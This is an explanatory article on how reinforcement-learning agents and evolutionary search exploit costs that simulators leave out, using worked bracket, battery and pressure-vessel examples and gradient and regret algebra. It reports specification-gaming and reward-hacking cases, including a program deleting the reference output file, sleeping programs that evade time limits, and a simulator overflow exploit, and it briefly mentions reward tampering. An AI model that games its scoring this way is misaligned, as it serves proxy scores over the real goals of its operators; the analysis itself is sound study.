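# How reinforcement-learning agents exploit costs missing from simulators

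## The parts of a simulated design problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high numerical score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists Go, poker, the control of plasma in fusion reactors and the design of computer chips among the method's successes. The agent usually needs a great many trials, and trials on real equipment are slow and expensive, so engineers often train it in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real system and computes the results of a design or an action. The agent's score then includes only the costs that the simulator computes. If the simulator omits a real cost, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it and may recommend a design that is cheap in simulation but expensive to build or run.

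### A bracket with three dimensions

Suppose a company needs a metal bracket to hold the motor of a delivery drone. It lets an agent choose the design, d, which consists of three dimensions: the bracket's thickness, its width, and the depth of a pocket that a milling machine will cut into one face to save weight. The simulator uses d to compute the bracket's weight and the highest stress in the metal under load. The score subtracts one euro for every 100 grams, which is the company's estimate of what carrying that weight will cost over the drone's life, and subtracts a large penalty if the stress exceeds a safe limit. A safe 600-gram bracket therefore scores −6, and scores closer to zero are better. Neither the simulator nor the score includes the time the milling takes.

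The general vocabulary comes from problems with many steps, such as flying the drone. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard account. At each step, the agent observes a state (such as the drone's position, speed and battery charge) and picks an action (a setting for the rotors). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number for that step. Control engineers use costs where reinforcement-learning researchers use rewards, and a cost is a negative reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one flight. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode. Often a discount makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at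 the start.

A simulator for such a problem has two distinct parts. The transition model gives the state that follows from each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state. The reward function assigns a reward to each step. For the bracket, the stress and weight calculation serves as the transition model, and the euro charges are the reward function.

Choosing a bracket is a one-step problem. The action is the whole design, the simulator returns one reward, and the episode ends. Murphy calls this structure a bandit, a problem in which the state never changes. The practical reason for setting up design work this way, given in *Optimal mesh generation for a non-iterative grid-converged solution of flow* (2024), is that once the agent has found the best solution to a fixed problem, there is no next problem to solve. Design work can also be set up as a many-step problem.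 In *Investigation of reinforcement learning for shape optimization of profile extrusion dies* (2022), agents shaped dies, the tools that give an extruded profile its cross-section. Some agents proposed the finished geometry directly, and others altered it little by little over many steps. When the result of a many-step problem is a policy that someone will adopt, the policy is the agent's recommendation and can take the place of d.

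### How trial and score change a policy

At the start of training the policy is close to random. Viquerat, Duvigneau and colleagues (2021), in *Policy-based optimization*, describe a one-step algorithm that shows plainly how scores improve it. Their policy is a bell-shaped probability distribution over designs, and neural networks set its centre and its spread. Training repeats four operations:

1. The agent draws a batch of designs from the distribution.
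2. The simulator computes a reward for each.
3. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and sets every below-average result to zero.
4. It adjusts the networks so that the above-average designs become more probable in the next batch.

In symbols, the algorithm adjusts the network parameters θ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a)\,\max\left(\frac{r(a)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r},\,0\right)\right]$$

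where a is an action (for the bracket, a design), π_θ(a) is the probability density that the policy gives it, r(a) is its reward, and μ_r and σ_r are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. Take a batch of four brackets that score −10, −9, −7 and −6. The average is −8 and the standard deviation about 1.6. The first two brackets get a weight of zero, the third 0.63 and the fourth 1.26, so the update makes both of the better brackets more probable and counts the last one twice as heavily. The algorithm drops the below-average designs because they can destabilise learning.

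Other algorithms differ in the details. Q-learning, for instance, estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. In all of them, the merit of a design affects the policy only through the reward. An engineer may see that a bracket will be slow to mill, but that information doesn't appear in the formula.

An earlier experiment applied the same loop to a real engineering problem. In *Direct shape optimization through deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues had an agent draw two-dimensional shapes by placing up to four points, which the program joined with smooth curves. A fluid simulator computed the flow around each shape. The reward was the ratio of lift to drag, relative to that of a plain cylinder, and a shape that made the simulation fail scored −5. The agent updated its policy after every 50 shapes. With all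 four points free, its performance levelled off after roughly 3,000 shapes, and it produced wing-like shapes although nobody had given it any knowledge of aerodynamics.

The experiment's handling of the shape's area is the part most relevant to missing costs. The original reward had no term for area, and with three movable points, the agent's best shape had an area of 2.73, against 3.14 for the cylinder. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the cylinder's area, the new best shape had an area of 3.18 and a lift-to-drag ratio about 30% lower. They added this constraint as a demonstration, so it isn't a real cost that someone forgot. But the result shows that the agent didn't control area until the reward included it, and that some of the earlier performance depended on area being unconstrained.

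### The simulated reward, the true reward and the missing cost

Three symbols make it possible to talk about such gaps exactly. R_sim(d) is the simulated reward: the score that the simulator gives design d, which the agent learns to maximize. R_true(d) is the true reward: the score the designers would give d if they counted every cost they care about. M(d) is the missing cost: the real cost of d that the simulated reward leaves out, written as a positive number in the same units. They are tied together by an identity:

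R_sim(d) = R_true(d) + M(d)

The simulated score is too high by the cost it leaves out. Suppose the 600-gram bracket has a deep pocket that costs 4 euros to mill, while a plainer 700-gram bracket costs only 1 euro to mill.

| Design | R_sim(d) | M(d) | R_true(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bracket, 700 g | −7 | 1 | −8 |
| Pocketed bracket, 600 g | −6 | 4 | −10 |

The simulator ranks the pocketed bracket first. Anyone who pays for the milling would rank it second.

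M depends on the design, so it can be small for one bracket and large for another. The identity also assumes that what the simulator does compute is correct. If its stress calculation were wrong, the two scores would differ for another reason, which needs separate treatment. If the agent produces a policy for a task with many steps, d stands for that policy, and all three quantities are expected totals over an episode.

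In practice, only R_sim is available as a number. The designers hold R_true partly in their heads, and M is unknown because nobody modeled it. Researchers who want to measure the gap therefore sometimes create it themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this in a small artificial environment, calling the two rewards "proxy" and "true". Because the difference between them is known in advance, the effect of a remedy can be measured exactly, but this setup removes the hardest part of the real problem, which is finding out what is missing.

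### Reward hacking, specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the specified reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Moving from the plain bracket to the pocketed one does this, raising R_sim from −7 to −6 and lowering R_true from −8 to −10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a policy, in which a drone earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while draining its battery to a dangerous level.

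*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its best-known example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down. Many papers treat the two terms as synonyms, including *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a testbed for studying the behaviour in language models. For design problems, the comparison of two scores is the more useful idea. The pocketed bracket holds the motor, so in an ordinary sense the agent has done the task, but the score ranked a better available bracket second.

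*Countdown-Code* defines Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as the claim that the correlation between the proxy and the true objective eventually breaks down as optimization pressure increases. In a simulated design problem, R_sim is the proxy and R_true is the true objective. R_sim may track R_true well for brackets that engineers have drawn before but badly for those found by a long search.

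None of these requires the agent to interfere with the program that computes the score, which is called reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists tampering as a category of reward hacking, while *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes it as a related line of work. Under either classification, the bracket example involves no tampering, because the agent can only submit three dimensions and cannot edit files, so the scoring program runs as written. The agent needs only to prefer a score of −6 to one of −7, without any concept of milling or any aim of hiding its cost.

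### Why every simulator omits something

A simulator that left nothing out would be as complicated as the system it represents, so there would be little point in having it. Each effect it includes takes effort to model, data to calibrate, and computing time on every run. The computing time matters a great deal when an agent needs thousands of runs. The airfoil experiment used two-dimensional flow at low speed partly because this limited the computation while keeping the difficult features of the problem.

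Some effects are also hard to model regardless of budget. Antonova and Cruciani (2017) point out in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* that robot simulators handle rigid bodies of known mass and shape well, but friction and soft bodies poorly. The problem is worse in other fields. Simulators of data networks need heavy simplification to reach the scale of the internet, and some leading models of student knowledge have error rates close to those of random guessing when tested on real students.

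Adding detail to a simulator is not always the best use of effort, either. Antonova and Cruciani wanted a robot called Baxter to hold a tool between two fingers and swing it to a chosen angle. They wrote a simple simulator with a two-link arm and a rough friction model, and added random errors of up to 10% to the friction and random delays to the robot's movements. A policy trained in it succeeded on the real robot in about 93% of trials with the tool they had modeled and about 83% with a second tool of a different material, over 30 trials each. Policies trained in V-REP, a much more detailed simulator, failed completely, and the robot swung the tool in random directions or dropped it. Antonova and Cruciani attribute this to V-REP's oversimplified model of how a robot carries out commands. This is one task on one robot, and V-REP lacked a piece of physics rather than a cost in the reward.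 Still, it is decent evidence that a simulator can leave out a great deal and remain useful if it keeps what the task depends on.

They therefore recommend modeling only the dynamics relevant to the task, and using domain expertise to decide what is relevant. The same reasoning supports leaving costs out of a reward. If every bracket the company has ever made took about the same time to mill, a milling term would have added work for the programmers without changing any decision. Other omissions are unintentional. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions in a task specification are most likely details that never occurred to the designer. In both cases, the simulator reflects the designs people had in mind when they wrote it, but an agent that searches over all thicknesses, widths and pocket depths will also try brackets they didn't consider.

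## How an absent cost becomes a cost of zero

A reward is a sum, and the total doesn't show whether a term is missing. When the agent tries a bracket with an unusually deep pocket, the simulator returns a score whether or not anyone has considered the cost of milling it. An omitted cost therefore has the same effect on training as a cost that somebody investigated and found to be zero.

### The missing term in the gradient

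For a one-step problem, the algebra is short. Training tries to raise the average simulated reward of the designs that the policy draws:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_{sim}(d)\right]$$

As before, θ stands for the policy's parameters and π_θ(d) for the probability density it gives to design d. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Writing the average as an integral and using the fact that ∇π = π ∇log π gives

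$$\nabla J = \int R_{sim}(d)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_{sim}(d)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(d)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. The vector ∇log π_θ(d) points in the direction that makes design d more probable, and the reward scales it. The simulator supplies only the reward, which is one number per design.

The bracket's reward consists of a weight charge W(d) and a stress penalty S(d), both with a minus sign, so the gradient splits into two parts:

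$$\nabla J = -\mathbb{E}\left[W(d)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(d)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[S(d)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(d)\right]$$

Suppose one programmer learns that the workshop mills brackets for free, adds a milling term and sets it to zero. That term contributes the average of zero times a vector, which is zero. Another programmer never thinks of milling and writes nothing, which also contributes zero. If both start from the same random seed, they will get identical policies, although only the first knows that milling is free. The same is true of Q-learning and the algorithm of Viquerat and colleagues, since both learn only from the rewards. To distinguish "costs nothing" from "cost unknown", the programmers would have to supply more than a single total, such as a range of possible milling costs.

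The gradient of the true reward has one more part:

$$\nabla J_{true} = \nabla J - \mathbb{E}\left[M(d)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(d)\right]$$

A choice between two brackets shows the effect of omitting milling costs. The policy picks the 600-gram pocketed bracket with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the 700-gram plain one otherwise. The average simulated reward is −6p − 7(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the derivative is 0.25, so training makes the pocketed bracket more probable. With the milling costs of 4 and 1 euros included, the average is −10p − 8(1 − p) and the derivative at the same point is −0.5. The milling costs contribute −0.75 to the derivative, so including them would make training reduce the pocketed bracket's probability.

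Omitting a cost may do little harm if it happens to rise and fall with a cost that the reward includes. If heavier brackets always took longer to mill, the penalty on weight would also limit milling time. In this example, however, milling a pocket reduces weight but takes time, so the two costs move in opposite directions. The agent may start with a policy that avoids deep pockets, perhaps because it was trained on existing drawings, but the updates include no milling cost that would keep it avoiding them.

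### When the simulated ranking is wrong

A missing cost doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Let d′ be the design with the higher simulated score. The choice is wrong if the true reward nevertheless ranks d higher:

R_sim(d′) > R_sim(d) and R_true(d) > R_true(d′)

Replacing R_true with R_sim − M in the second inequality and rearranging gives a single condition:

M(d′) − M(d) > R_sim(d′) − R_sim(d) > 0

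Choosing d′ is a mistake if its extra missing cost exceeds its simulated advantage, which must be positive or the agent wouldn't have picked d′. For the brackets, the extra milling cost is 3 euros and the simulated advantage is 1 euro, so the ranking reverses. If the pocket added only 50 cents of milling, the agent's choice would be correct despite the omission. Only the difference in missing cost between designs matters, so a missing cost of 1,000 euros that varies by 50 cents wouldn't change the ranking here. When two brackets have nearly equal simulated scores, a difference of a few cents can reverse their order. The condition gives only the direction of the mistake, and the size of the loss also depends on how the agent searches.

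A missing cost that is the same for every design therefore does not change which design is chosen. If the missing cost M is constant, the missing part of the gradient is M times the average of ∇log π_θ(d), which is always zero because the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is. Suppose the simulator leaves out only a 4-euro inspection that every bracket needs. The true rewards are then −10 for the pocketed bracket and −11 for the plain one, in the same order as the simulated rewards.

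The forecast is still wrong by 4 euros, and someone may act on it. If the company could buy a finished bracket at a total cost of 9 euros, making one would look better at the simulated figure of −6, but buying is better at the true figure of −10. So the missing cost has to be equal across every option the company is considering, including options that nobody simulated.

In problems with many steps, a cost that is the same at every step usually adds up to different totals for different policies, because policies differ in how many steps they take. If a drone needs a human supervisor who is paid 50 cents a minute and the reward omits that pay, the missing cost is 10 euros for a 20-minute route and 15 euros for a 30-minute route.

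### Why cases from evolutionary search apply

Many of the documented cases of false zeros come from evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and discards many of the others. In engineering work, a fitness function takes the place of the reward, and candidates with higher fitness tend to have more offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search from the researchers involved.

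The argument about missing terms doesn't depend on gradients, so it carries over in both directions. If design d has fitness F(d) and makes up a share p(d) of the population, selection changes that share to

$$p_{new}(d) = \frac{p(d)\,g(F(d))}{\sum_x p(x)\,g(F(x))}$$

where g is some increasing function. Deleting a term from F and setting it to zero produce the same F, and so the same next generation. A reinforcement-learning agent that meets the same design under the same scoring rule gets the same false score for it, and its update makes the design more probable to the same extent as if the score were honest.

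The two methods differ in how they generate new candidates. Random changes to a program's text can produce a bizarre solution in one step, while an agent that gradually adjusts a bell-shaped distribution might never reach it. Lehman and colleagues also chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. The cases are therefore good evidence of how an exploit scores once a search has found it, but not of how often a reinforcement-learning agent would find one.

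### Terms that nobody wrote

In the simplest case, the simulator has no term for the cost at all. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes an artificial world that had many energy costs but was missing one. Its organisms, controlled by small neural networks, move, eat, fight and mate. Each of seven behaviours uses energy in proportion to how strongly the organism performs it. Neurons and the connections between them also use energy, as does a fixed drain at every time step, and the total rises with the organism's strength.

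In early versions, however, parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring, so each birth created new energy. Yaeger repeatedly saw populations of what he called "indolent cannibals", most often in these early versions. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them and ate the dead. Once parents had to supply the newborn's energy, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

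*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes a species that mated mostly to produce children it could eat. But Yaeger found that the cannibals still appeared when he removed the food that dead organisms left behind, so he concluded that the main benefit of the behaviour was having mates nearby. Giving birth took no energy, which probably made the behaviour more common but wasn't its only cause. PolyWorld also differs from a design problem in that survival was the only fitness function once a population could sustain itself. Organisms had to balance the energy they gained against the energy they used, and this was easier because births used none.

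GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, is a cleaner example. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg randomly changes the code, then produces more new variants from those that pass more tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes an early trial on a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The researchers had five tests for functions such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature, because doing so did not lower the score. Adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

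Reinforcement-learning agents have also exploited missing penalties. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 bicycle simulation, in which the agent earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost none for moving away. It learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal. On any loop that isn't perfectly centred, the bicycle moves closer to the goal for part of the way and farther away for the rest, and only moving closer affected the reward. Another entry describes the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues (2019). When the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to pick up a box and run with it endlessly.

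### Costs outside the meter

Sometimes designers include a term for the right kind of cost, but it measures only part of that cost. In one GenProg project, the researchers wanted to rule out repairs that ran forever, so their fitness function limited the processor time a program could use. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time. Weimer lists the same behaviour among the surprises that led his group to isolate GenProg from the rest of the computer.

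For most programs, processor time is a reasonable proxy for waiting time. A program stuck in a busy loop uses roughly a second of processor time for every second that passes, so a ten-second limit would stop it after about ten seconds. A sleeping program performs no computation, so its processor time would not increase even if its user waited a year. This kind of zero is harder to notice than a missing term, because someone checking the scoring code for a time limit would find one.

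The bracket could go wrong in the same way. If the company adds a charge for every minute on the milling machine, but not for the worker who files off the rough edges by hand, a shape that mills quickly but needs a lot of filing would look cheap. Raising the price of machine time might make this worse, because it increases the reward for shifting work from milling to hand filing.

Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program would pass a test that only requires finishing within ten seconds, because it finishes immediately.

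### Costs that fall due after the episode

A simulator can measure a cost correctly and still never subtract it from the reward, because the episode ends too early. In an invented example, an agent chooses how to charge a delivery drone's battery. Fast charging allows more deliveries and earns 510 euros a month, while gentle charging earns 500. Fast charging wears the battery out in 10 months and gentle charging in 30, and a new battery costs 300 euros. The simulator tracks the wear correctly and subtracts 300 euros from the reward whenever it replaces a battery. But each training episode starts with a new battery and lasts one month, so it ends before the battery needs replacing.

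| Charging policy | R_sim per month | M per month | R_true per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 510 | 30 | 480 |
| Gentle | 500 | 10 | 490 |

No battery fails during training, so the simulated total never includes the cost of replacing one. Per month, that cost is the battery's price divided by the number of months it lasts. One policy looks 10 euros better than the other in simulation, but its missing battery cost is 20 euros higher. The agent therefore learns the wrong policy, even though every formula in the simulator is correct.

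Longer episodes would fix this but take more computing time. The designers could instead keep the one-month episode and, at its end, subtract 300 euros times the fraction of the battery's life used that month. The deduction would be 30 euros for fast charging and 10 for gentle charging, which restores the true ranking.

Discounting causes a milder form of the same effect, even when episodes are long. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a battery replacement 300 days away counts for about 5% of its price, or 15 euros. Unless the company actually discounts money at that rate, the agent's objective leaves out most of the cost.

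### Numbers that fail

The last way a cost can become zero is through arithmetic. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums for each 10 metres of cable. The aircraft weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. A program's score is the sum of its penalties for stopping away from a target distance, putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, and exceeding what the aircraft's structure can bear, so a perfect program scores zero.

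The designers had thus penalized excessive force in several ways. Yet Lehman and colleagues, who describe the system as being on an aircraft carrier, report that in 1997 the search almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected this to take many generations. The cause turned out to be an overflow in the simulator. An overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the memory set aside for it. A 16-bit whole number, for instance, runs from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value gives 0. The evolved programs created forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which meant no strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot.

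The case borders on an error in the simulated physics, because the force was wrong before any penalty was calculated. But if the scoring in 1997 matched that in Feldt's paper, a program also had to stop the aircraft near the target to score well. The simulator must then have recorded zero stress while still simulating the stop, so the program received no penalty for the braking force.

For comparison, the 80 evolved programs in Feldt's published experiment succeeded in 87% of 10,000 test landings on average, and the best program succeeded in 96%. Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because every evolved program depends on it.

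A score can also be wrong without an overflow. Weimer describes a case in which GenProg and the test program for the language PHP interpreted a process's exit code differently, so a program that always crashed counted as having passed. In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and a file with the correct output. One variant deleted the file, which is closer to reward tampering. The scoring function then had nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others in its generation.

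A penalty for failed simulations, like the one in the airfoil experiment, works when the program can detect the failure. It would not have caught the aircraft programs, because a force that has overflowed to zero looks the same as a force that is actually zero.

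## Why optimization favours designs with large unmodeled costs

An agent searches for the design with the highest simulated score, R_sim(d) = R_true(d) + M(d), where R_true(d) is the true reward and M(d) is the missing cost. A design can therefore score well because it is good or because it has a large missing cost. Between two designs of equal true reward, the agent favours the one with the larger missing cost. If someone picked designs without looking at the score, the missing cost would do moderate harm, because it would be high for some designs and low for others.

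### A vessel with a thin wall

In an invented example, a factory needs a steel pressure vessel, and the only design choice is the wall thickness t, from 0.1 to 10 centimetres. The steel costs 100t euros. Thinner walls fail more often, and the expected cost of failures over the vessel's life is 400/t euros. The true cost is 100t + 400/t euros. Its slope, 100 − 400/t², is zero at t = 2. There, the steel and the failures cost 200 euros each, and the total is at its minimum of 400 euros.

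Suppose the simulator computes the price of the steel but doesn't model failures, so R_sim = −100t and M = 400/t.

| Thickness (cm) | Simulated cost (€) | Missing cost (€) | True cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,010 |

The agent picks the thinnest wall and reports a cost of 10 euros, but the factory pays 4,010, about ten times the cost of the best vessel. A thickness drawn at random from the whole range would cost 691 euros on average, including 186 for failures. The agent's design therefore costs nearly six times as much as a random choice, and its missing cost is more than 20 times the average.

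The early part of the search lowers the total cost. An agent that thins the wall from 5 centimetres to 2 saves 300 euros of steel and adds 120 euros of failures. Below 2 centimetres, further thinning adds more in failures than it saves in steel, and the losses grow quickly. Going from 0.5 centimetres to 0.1 saves 40 euros of steel and adds 3,200 euros of failures. The simulated score doesn't reflect this change. In that score, each centimetre removed saves 100 euros at any thickness, so the agent's incentive to thin the wall is as strong at 0.2 centimetres as at 5.

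If a factory rule forbids walls thinner than 0.5 centimetres, the agent chooses 0.5 and reports a cost of 50 euros, but the actual cost is 850. With the rule, the agent's vessel costs 450 euros more than the best vessel, down from 3,610 without it, even though the rule doesn't model failures. In both cases the agent chooses the thinnest wall allowed, so whoever sets the minimum effectively chooses the thickness.

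### A bound on the loss

The vessel illustrates a general limit on the damage. Let d_sim be the design with the highest simulated reward and d_true the design with the highest true reward. The regret is the true reward lost by choosing d_sim, or R_true(d_true) − R_true(d_sim). Replacing R_true with R_sim − M and regrouping gives

regret = [M(d_sim) − M(d_true)] − [R_sim(d_sim) − R_sim(d_true)]

The second bracket can't be negative, because no design has a higher simulated reward than d_sim. Dropping it leaves

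regret ≤ M(d_sim) − M(d_true)

For the vessel, the bound is 4,000 − 200 = 3,800 euros, and the actual regret is 3,610 euros. The 190-euro difference is the cost of the steel that the thin wall actually saves. Under the 0.5-centimetre rule, the bound is 600 euros and the regret is 450 euros.

The same equation shows that a perfect search of an incomplete simulator never returns a design with a smaller missing cost than the true best design. Regret can't be negative, because d_true is the best design, so M(d_sim) must be at least as large as M(d_true). The search need not return the design with the largest missing cost, because that design may do badly on the costs that the simulator counts. For the vessel it does, because failures become more expensive all the way down to the design with the cheapest steel.

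Designers rarely know either of the missing costs in the bound, but they may know a range. If the missing cost lies between 0 and 50 euros for every possible design, the regret can't exceed 50 euros. If the search is imperfect but finds a design that scores within 5 euros of the best simulated reward, the bound grows by at most 5 euros.

### When the loss has no limit

The bound does not limit how far the missing cost of the chosen design can rise. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

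Optimization often, but not always, pushes ignored variables to extremes. If a simulator ignores the colour of the vessel, the agent still has no reason to choose an extreme colour. The push occurs when an ignored variable competes with a counted one for a scarce resource. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition mathematically and prove when it leads to disaster.

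In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a human's utility U rises with each one. A constraint function C also rises with each attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so every attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then moves step by step through possible states and eventually maximizes the proxy utility. The model makes no other assumption about how the robot searches.

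When the robot settles in a final state, every uncounted attribute must be at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could reduce that attribute a little and spend the freed resource on a counted one. This would raise the proxy utility, so the state wouldn't be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, depending on how bad the lower bounds are.

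Their main theorem says when the outcome is bad. It requires that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and some uncounted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives utility below u, however low u is and whichever attributes the proxy counts. The proof has four steps:

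1. Fix a level u. Compactness guarantees that among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility.
2. Start from that state, lower an uncounted attribute, and use the freed resource to raise a counted one. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy utility.
3. No state with utility of at least u has a proxy utility that high, so the new state must have utility below u.
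4. The robot keeps raising the proxy utility until it passes the level found in step 1. From then on, its state has utility below u.

The compactness condition is also necessary. For cases where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the robot maximizes the proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. They also give diminishing returns as a familiar case where the condition holds. If the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then, under some technical assumptions, trade-offs that are worthwhile at first must eventually become harmful.

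The vessel follows this pattern, with low spending on steel and low spending on failures as its two attributes. The two costs always multiply to at least 40,000, so the agent can reduce one only by raising the other. If the factory allowed walls of any thickness above zero, the agent would keep thinning them and the cost of failures would grow without limit. At a thickness of a thousandth of a centimetre, failures would cost 400,000 euros.

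Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In their plot, true utility rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimizes the proxy. A simple numerical example shows the same pattern, assuming no attribute can go below zero. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, utility is 16. Moving resources to revenue and engagement first raises utility to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, but utility is then only 14.1, lower than at the start. This loss is small because the attributes can't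 fall below zero. An unlimited loss would require attributes that can fall much further.

The theorem describes where optimization ends, but not how long the robot takes to pass the best point, and a real search may stop before then. For that reason, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works on limiting optimization power as a safeguard against misspecified objectives.

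### Free joints and infinitely many bars

Structural engineers met this kind of missing cost long before anyone trained an agent. A truss is a frame of straight bars that meet at joints. Michell (1904), in *The Limits of Economy of Material in Frame-structures*, looked for the frame that carries given forces with the least material. His formula for the volume adds up each bar's length times the force in it, divided by the stress the material can safely bear, but it has no term for joints.

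Michell proved that a frame carries its forces with the least possible material if it passes a test. It must be possible to deform the space around the frame slightly so that every bar under tension stretches and every bar under compression shortens, all by the same fraction of their length, while no other line in the space changes by a larger fraction. Many of the frames that pass have bars along two families of curves that cross at right angles. When a load hangs midway between two supports and the frame must stay on one side of the line between them, the frame that uses the least material is a semicircle with all of its infinitely many radii.

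All those bars save only a modest amount of material. In units where the load, half the span and the safe stresses all equal 1, Michell's formula gives a volume of π, or about 3.14. Armaos (2013), in *A Study of Joint Cost Inclusion in Linear Programming Optimization*, calculated 3.46 for a truss with five joints under the same load and 4.00 for one with four. Going from five joints to infinitely many saves about 9% of the material, which is worthwhile only if joints are free.

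*Optimal Layout of Cantilever Trusses*, by Prager, adds a fixed weight c for each joint. His example is a truss two and a half times as tall as its base is wide, with a sideways load at the tip. The table gives the total weight, in the same units as c, of his best trusses with 3, 6 and 11 joints at four values of c.

| Joints | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
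| 6 | 41.1 | 44.1 | 53.1 | 65.1 |
| 11 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 58.4 | 80.4 |

When joints weigh nothing, the 11-joint truss is the best of the three, and a truss with more joints would be better still. The 6-joint truss is best when c, the weight of each joint, is between 0.942 and 3.627, and the 3-joint truss is best when joints are heavier. At c = 2, a designer who ignored the joints' weight and chose the 11-joint truss over the 6-joint one would save 4.7 units of bars but add 10 units of joints.

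Beyond 11 joints, more bars could save at most the remaining 36.4 units, while the weight of the joints would grow without limit. The unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore also occurs in an established branch of engineering. Prager calls Michell's frames impractical but useful, because they give a lower limit on the bar material that any truss needs. The same holds for other incomplete simulators. If M is never negative, no design can have a true reward above the best simulated reward. The 10 euros reported for the vessel is a poor forecast but a correct lower limit on what any vessel will cost.

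*Rationalization of trusses generated via layout optimization* (He and Gilbert, 2015) describes another penalty for joints, which E. W. Parkes proposed in 1975. Parkes's method adds a notional length s to every bar, so a bar of length l and cross-section a counts as (l + s)a of material instead of la. Replacing one long bar with ten short ones in a row raises the counted material by 9sa, so a designer no longer gains from endless subdivision. Prager cites the method as another way to enforce a finite number of joints. It also keeps the problem linear, so computers can solve large trusses quickly.

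Armaos tested the method on a long cantilever, a structure held at one end. Without the charge, the optimal truss had 729 joints. The first simplification removed most of them and increased the volume of the bars by only 2.3%, so hundreds of joints had saved very little material. The simplest truss had three joints and needed 35.7% more material than the original.

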